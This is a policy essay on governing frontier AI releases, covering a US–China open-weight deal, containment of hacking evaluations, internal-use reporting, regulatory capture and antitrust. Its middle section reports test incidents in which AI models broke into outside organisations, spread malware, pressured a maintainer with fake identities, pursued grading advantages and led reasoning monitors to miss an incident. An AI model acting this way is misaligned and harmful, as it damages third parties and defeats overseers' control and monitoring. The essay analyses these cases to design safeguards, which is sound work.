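A deal with China could cover only the publication of weights for models with strong hacking abilities, leaving aside who builds the strongest AI. Each government would require its own companies to offer such a model in hosted form for 90 days before publishing the weights. It would tell the other government the model's level of ability and the planned publication date. Testers and defenders on both sides would report any software flaws they found to the software's maker, whatever its nationality.

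The United States would gain time. Moonshot's interval would grow from 11 days to 90, and at 1,000 repairs a month, the extra 79 days would be enough to repair about 2,600 more flaws before attackers could download the model. American testers would also have a predictable period to examine each Chinese model.

China would also get the repairs, since its users install the same updates. It would get official notice of American open-weight releases, and its companies could show foreign customers that outsiders had tested their models. The delay would also protect China's own infrastructure, because criminals can use an open Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. Chinese companies would bear most of the burden at first, since they publish the strongest open weights. Beijing might therefore want more in return, such as a promise that US export controls won't interrupt software updates and flaw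 reports to Chinese users.

The deal should probably exclude access to Mythos itself. Washington withheld it from Britain in June and is very unlikely to grant it to China. Chinese defenders can now use K3.1 Pro on their own software, and for American software they mainly need the maker's fixes.

Each side would quickly notice a breach but could not undo it, and a company could claim that someone had leaked the weights. The United States might have more trouble keeping its promise than China would. The June executive order rules out mandatory licensing, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the government could make an American developer wait. Like the six-country agreement, this one would need to let members end the wait early if an outsider published a comparable model, and it should be open to other countries from the start.

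## Does a rule on release come too late?

A waiting period before publication does not prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Several were not yet on sale, and one was never intended for sale.

### What happened in the tests

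The most serious known incident is the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of it. OpenAI was running a test with 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Copies of the research model that were stuck on these tasks got onto the internet, left messages for one another and looked for the answers at Hugging Face.

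Most of the copies already had the right answer. Many continued the attack because, according to their written reasoning, they expected the grading program to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's program did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some copies refused to take part.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests. The test also lacked the standard instructions and controls of the customer version. In a later experiment, those safeguards cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

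The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs. The security company Irregular had supplied the test environments, which should have had no internet access but did. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

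Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and acted recklessly. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

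AI agents also took unauthorised action against real people or organisations during government testing, in 10 of the 122 test runs covered by UK AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

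*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta blamed Irregular for a similar incident. Problems at one supplier therefore affected at least three developers. Irregular says it has fixed all the issues it knows of on its side.

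| Who ran or commissioned the test | Who was affected | What was missing | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | Monitoring, and the controls in the customer version | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Several organisations | A sealed network and live monitoring | 30 July, with a fourth incident in September |
| UK AISI | GitHub users, including a software maintainer | Limits on internet use and live monitoring | 4 August |
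| Meta | One company | A sealed network | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | A sealed network | 18 September |

### The case for rules behind closed doors

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, wants safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases (Toh, 2026, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*). In a letter to Meta, a US senator called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

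MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, think companies won't slow down by themselves, because each fears that a rival will gain a permanent lead. They write that the models involved had not been released, which isn't quite right. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on general release in July, copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset and took two of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI counted. But it was running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so a law that applied only to the version on sale would not have covered it.

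Woodward and Rogoyski also think regulators pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to containment. They dislike talk of models "going rogue" because it shifts responsibility away from the people who turned off the safeguards. That is fair, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both since concluded that the models' behaviour was part of the problem. Containment is easier to regulate than model behaviour, because an inspector can check whether a network is sealed but can't yet reliably check whether a model will behave safely.

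Strict release rules could even make the problem worse. As Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the companies that build the most advanced systems use them internally first. If launching a model becomes slower and more expensive, a company has more reason to keep using it privately, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

Mistakes made long before a model's release can also contribute to deliberate attacks. A Belfer Center paper by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026), *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, examines how errors by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

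A developer could train a model on dangerous material and guard the weights badly. A thief could then post them online, a hosting site could be slow to remove them, and an understaffed agency could overlook the warning. A rule about release decisions would not apply, because the developer never decided to release anything.

### Safer tests

A release framework would require more tests with the safeguards off, often run by outside bodies. The incidents happened under those conditions, so the framework needs rules for testers as well as developers.

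Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the practices described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should keep the environment off the internet by default and confirm before each test that it is sealed. They should tell the model what it may and may not touch, make sure the task has a solution, and monitor the run as it happens. An inspector could check most of this by trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment.

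An inspector could use an unannounced drill to test the response to an alarm. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Reporting internal use

A reporting rule could require developers to tell a regulator which models above a capability threshold they use internally, what those models may connect to and which safeguards are off. Developers would also have to report any case in which a model reached a system it wasn't allowed to. That requirement would have covered the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff saw in May.

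Without such a duty, outsiders learn what companies choose to tell them. Days after OpenAI's first disclosure, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Irregular says the affected developers heard about their incidents in late July, but Google didn't confirm its own until September.

The rule would need to prioritize incidents. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of them. Developers could report minor incidents as monthly totals and send an immediate notice only when a model has reached somebody else's system.

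Checking the reports is harder. Victims can't be relied on to raise the alarm, as Anthropic's case shows. Spot checks wouldn't find much either. If an inspector had read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one of the six bad runs would have been only about 4%.

Inspectors would therefore have to search the records with software, and to test that software. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, including those of a fourth incident from January. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR, the outside group that was going to investigate. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An inspector could plant a few fake incidents in the records and check whether the company's search finds them.

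The inspector should also look at network records, which list connections regardless of what the model wrote about them. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

### Guarding the weights

A thief who copies an unreleased model's weights gets its abilities without the filters that protect the public version. A model might also break out of its test environment and reach its developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters in July. OpenAI has since restricted access to its weights further. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

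Outside security experts could test these defences by trying to break in, without telling most of the staff when. They could also check that a physical limit restricts how much data the machines holding a model's weights can send out each day. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 280 days to copy the whole model over the network. The limit would be easier to keep for a research model than for one that answers millions of customers, and it wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a disk.

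### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators could do much of this checking, if they can see what they need without asking for each item. For example, METR's agreement with Anthropic over the test incidents allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The investigation runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it.

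Outsiders can't watch the evaluators work, but a company could publish its contract with them. Readers could then see who pays, who can end the arrangement and whether the company can block the release of a finding. The evaluators could also publish how many of their requests the company refused, since a high number would be a warning even if the details stayed secret.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

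Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a model with a hidden fault could damage its successor before anyone outside the company knew about either model. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make models more capable). He suggests that a law could require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

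Two weeks is long enough for a lot of automated testing, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and a developer can do thousands of runs at once. An investigation like METR's would take longer. A developer four months ahead of its nearest rival would give up about 12% of its lead by waiting two weeks, a fairly small loss.

The 14-day wait would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, though. The wait is meant for testing, and the break-in happened during testing, so a delay helps only if the tests are contained.

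To verify the wait, an embedded evaluator could compare the date when the model first became available with the records of who used it and for what. Both the date and the purpose of use could be disputed, because staff may use early versions during training, and a programmer who improves a general tool with the model may also speed up research. A stricter rule would begin the wait with the first usable copy and allow only named safety and testing accounts to use the model until the wait ends, so use by any other account would be a breach.

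### Does release still matter most?

A rule on release would still come in time to prevent most deliberate misuse, because far more people can use a model after it is released. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would use a model to attack somebody. A company with 5,000 employees would have about a 5% chance of employing such a person, while 100 million customers would include about 1,000. Companies also vet their staff, which they can't do with every customer.

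A developer can usually shut down an internal model as well. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model after the break-in, which it could not have done with published weights. The known damage from the test incidents was also limited. OpenAI's agents took some private data from Hugging Face but did not disable a hospital or a power grid.

However, the number of users is a poor guide to the risk of accidents. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while working for days with few restrictions, though nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. Anthropic found that the classifiers in its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the company's three main incidents, so for some tasks a model may be more dangerous inside the company than after public release.

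The strictest rules should therefore still apply to release, especially of open weights, but some duties should start earlier. In the six-country example, the duties to contain tests and protect the weights could begin on day 0, when the developer reports that its model has crossed the threshold. They would cost developers relatively little, since the large ones already have most of the tools.

Rules on internal use are harder to enforce across borders because inspectors would need access near trade secrets, and neither the United States nor China is likely to admit the other's inspectors. Each government would probably have to inspect its own companies and send the other members a short statement that the tests were contained and the weights secure. If the statement was false, the other members might find out only when a victim noticed, as Hugging Face did.

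## Would the framework entrench those who already lead?

Each step of the six-country example depends on a company, government or agency that is already powerful. A leading developer reports its own model, its home government tells the other members, and security agencies have much of the expertise needed for the tests. Critics fear that rules built this way would protect those who are ahead today.

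### Rules that only large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to protect themselves instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug reaches the market. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who defended the June order, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan imposes fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and startups can't.

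If testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of that revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%.

Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets (Fortune, 2026). Existing law partly supports his claim. The smaller company in the example would be exempt from California's main duties, which apply starting at $500 million in revenue.

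But exemptions can stop protecting startups over time. In October Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley because it treated any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As chips get cheaper, more startups can afford a training run of that size. Raising the limit to spare them would be risky, though, because better algorithms let developers build stronger models with the same computing power.

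Exempting small companies altogether would leave a gap, since people can download and customise a small model that has few guardrails. It would be safer to base the duty to test on what a model can do, and have the government pay for small developers' tests.

Restricted access can concentrate power even if compliance costs nothing. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access leaves a few companies and US agencies in control of AI's benefits, while money and attention go to guarding models instead of repairing vulnerable systems. As an example of this neglect, it cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of the main US civilian cybersecurity agency. That is nearly seven times what Anthropic pledged to Project Glasswing in April, including usage credits. But the proposed cut doesn't show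 that restrictions diverted money from repairs, and Glasswing itself paid for some repairs.

The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but it worries more about the precedent. The launch of Fable 5 is an example of how a safeguard can also serve a company's commercial interests. At launch, Fable 5 notified users of every switch to a weaker model except when a request looked like distillation, which helps competitors. AI researchers accused Anthropic of hampering open-source work. The company apologised and made these switches visible two days after the launch.

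### Should a chief executive set the terms?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei means what he says about the dangers of AI, but objects that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf expects the company to revise the proposals if they get in its way. A law that required everyone to copy Anthropic's existing practices would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more.

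Amodei wants to improve AI safety through a "race to the top", in which competitors copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers, and he writes that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. Anyone who believes this can find a safety argument for almost any rule that keeps Anthropic ahead, so his sincerity does little to prevent regulatory capture.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company can stay independent. Bank supervision works because the law requires it and banks fear large fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that would have a good reason to apply for a job at the company under review.

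Amodei's November plan addresses part of this concern, because it would make evaluators mandatory and let a government agency block Anthropic's own models. Karpf's objection to letting a company draft the details still holds. The October draft, for example, let evaluators certify themselves. Since the United States has only about five frontier developers, Khan suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

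Sacks prefers product liability to any approval process, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The EU has moved partly in this direction. From 9 December 2026 it treats software as a product under strict liability, so makers can owe damages for a defect even if they were careful. Liability requires less of a startup before launch than an approval process does, but it works badly for rare disasters that cost more than the company is worth.

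### Can competitors legally agree to wait?

Companies that arranged a waiting period among themselves could break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into that group. The paper discusses pauses in development, but an agreement to hold back finished models would raise the same problem.

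The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that waits on its own has made no agreement and faces little risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one company's failed test may still hold back another's product. A direct agreement between the companies carries the most risk, and the inspections and penalties it needs to work would help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

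Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to test this, because the company could owe three times the damage it caused if it lost.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that this fear already limits cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation by April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Just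 Security also acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may keep the companies from cooperating.

The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked that the new guidelines explicitly protect joint work on AI safety. Guidelines would not stop private lawsuits, so some supporters of this protection also want a law.

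The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, would let companies share information about listed dangers, such as cyber and biological weapons. They could also agree to delay or limit a release if they first told the Justice Department which risk they wanted to reduce and how. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for safety. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the overall risk.

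Just Security's article calls abuse highly unlikely under these conditions, though its authors helped to shape the bill. The bill has gaps. Companies would not have to wait for the department's approval, and their agreement could last indefinitely. The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts only in its provisions on exchanging information, not in those on agreements to delay. Companies that fixed prices would still struggle to prove that safety was their only purpose. But the department would have to keep companies' notices from the public, so a startup that builds on frontier models could lose access without learning that its suppliers had an agreement.

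Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Sacks told the companies to stop asking for one "so you can form a cartel". He also wrote that the easiest way for them not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, but such an agreement may be illegal without an exemption.

Felstead prefers a law that requires the pause, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Congress had passed neither an exemption nor a mandate by early December. If it passes an exemption first, it could limit each agreement to 90 days and have the notices published once they would no longer help attackers.

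### Producer states and dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all other countries to varying degrees. Even Britain is dependent, despite its strong researchers and respected testing institute. Google DeepMind, which began in London, belongs to an American company.

A release framework could deepen this dependence. The producer state would see test results first and could decide which foreign defenders to trust. It could also demand something in return for access. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in a deal for a large AI data centre. Attackers could still use open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts, so a dependent state might face advanced attacks without the best tools for defence.

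Dependent states are already in this position, though, and an agreement could give them rights they lack. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these states negotiate published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. British hospitals and banks had none of these protections during the June shutdown.

History suggests that promises won't be enough. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A dependent state therefore needs something it can use if a promise fails, and Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for several options:

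| Option | Approximate cost | Can a small country do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres and expert staff | No |
| Run an existing model on domestic computers | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes, for essential services |
| Adapt an open-weight model to local needs | Less than $10 million per model | Yes |
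| Test models independently | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yes, though sharing the work would be cheaper |
| Secure guaranteed access to foreign models | Mainly diplomatic concessions | Partly, and more easily as part of a group |

Running a model locally still takes expensive equipment. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $2 million at the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $31,000 each. Power, staff and enough capacity to serve a whole government would cost much more. The country should also store the weights itself, because a foreign website can stop offering a download as easily as a company can close an account, and it should practise switching to the local model.

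A local model will usually trail the best closed ones. It can still sort security alerts, review code and rank repairs by urgency, and no foreign government can switch it off. A presidential memorandum in June similarly told US national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

Countries can also pool their money. Ten small countries could each pay $15 million towards a $150 million computing centre that none of them could justify alone. They would have to agree in advance who gets priority if an attack hits several of them at once. The EU is planning four or five much larger centres with about 100,000 chips each, comparable to a frontier training cluster. Europe can afford the hardware, but it would still have to import the chips and lacks the leading laboratories' experience.

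Guaranteed access is the hardest remedy for a small country to get alone, because such a country has little to offer in exchange. A group that included the Netherlands would have more leverage, since the Dutch company ASML leads in making the machines used to produce advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a poor country would almost certainly get more protection today by spending on basic security, such as installing updates and protecting passwords, than by spending on training models.

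### Security agencies with early access

*Mythos moment is a wake-up call*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, warns that whoever holds the most powerful models may be tempted to use them against perceived adversaries. Intelligence agencies are especially tempted because they collect software flaws for spying. In the six-country example, government testers have the model for 30 days before national security teams and software makers get it. Just Security's article suggests that an antitrust exemption would let companies jointly give the US government more than the 30 days in the executive order. Ninety days would allow better tests, but it would also give an agency three times as long to search for flaws before most software makers could start.

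Hosted models could also expose a defender's weaknesses to the country that hosts them. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow the term "panopticon effect" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the centre of a network can watch the traffic as well as cut it off. An electricity company outside the US that checks its software with a hosted American model sends its code to an American company, which may also keep a record of the flaws the model finds. If the US government obtained those records, it would have a list of weaknesses in another country's grid. A local model avoids this, so a defender may prefer one for its most sensitive systems even if it finds fewer flaws.

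Secret rules also give officials leverage over companies. The Stimson Center worries that governments can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies that displease them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers other than Anthropic have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. If officials keep both the threshold and their reasons secret, outsiders can't tell whether they refused a customer on security or political grounds.

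Excluding the agencies would not solve this. In practice, no release agreement could stop a government from using models built in its own country, and intelligence officers know which attacks are realistic. It would be better to have intelligence officers write the secret test tasks and civilian testers run the model. The agency would learn whether the model had passed but would not receive thousands of new flaws. The civilian testers would need security clearances and far more money than CAISI has had, and a determined agency might still get the model by another route.

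### What would the protections cost?

The framework could include a protection against each of these dangers, but most would make it slower or less secret.

| Protection | Whom it restrains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons for each restriction or refusal | Officials and developers | Extra work, and possible clues for attackers |
| Open entry for new developers and defenders | Leading companies | Longer queues for tests, and public money |
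| Seats for dependent states | Producer states | Slower decisions, and more people who could leak |
| Civilian testing | Security agencies | Time to train and clear staff |
| End dates for restrictions and exemptions | All of them | Repeated reviews, and a risk of lifting a restriction too early |

Under the six-country agreement, officials can already act first in an emergency and explain within days, so publishing their reasons need not slow them down. In biology, they would have to leave more out of what they publish, because even a summary might help an attacker.

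Opening the framework to newcomers could slow testing considerably. One testing team that spends 30 days on each model can test about 12 a year. If five leading developers submit two models each, the team can keep up. If five newcomers also submit one each that year, three models will be waiting at the end of it, and the next one submitted will wait about three months for its test to begin. Governments should therefore pay for a second team before they invite more developers, or the delays will help the leaders keep their position.

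Seats for dependent states raise the risk of leaks. If each government independently has a 2% chance of leaking the full results of a test, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six governments and 33% with twenty. If the 14 added governments elected three of their number to see the full results, the chance would be about 17%, but the other 11 would get only a short warning and would have to trust their representatives. None of the seats should carry a veto.

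End dates on exclusive access would help even if the other protections failed, because the company or agency that had the access would lose it on a known day. Attackers would also know the date, so software makers would have to finish their repairs by then.
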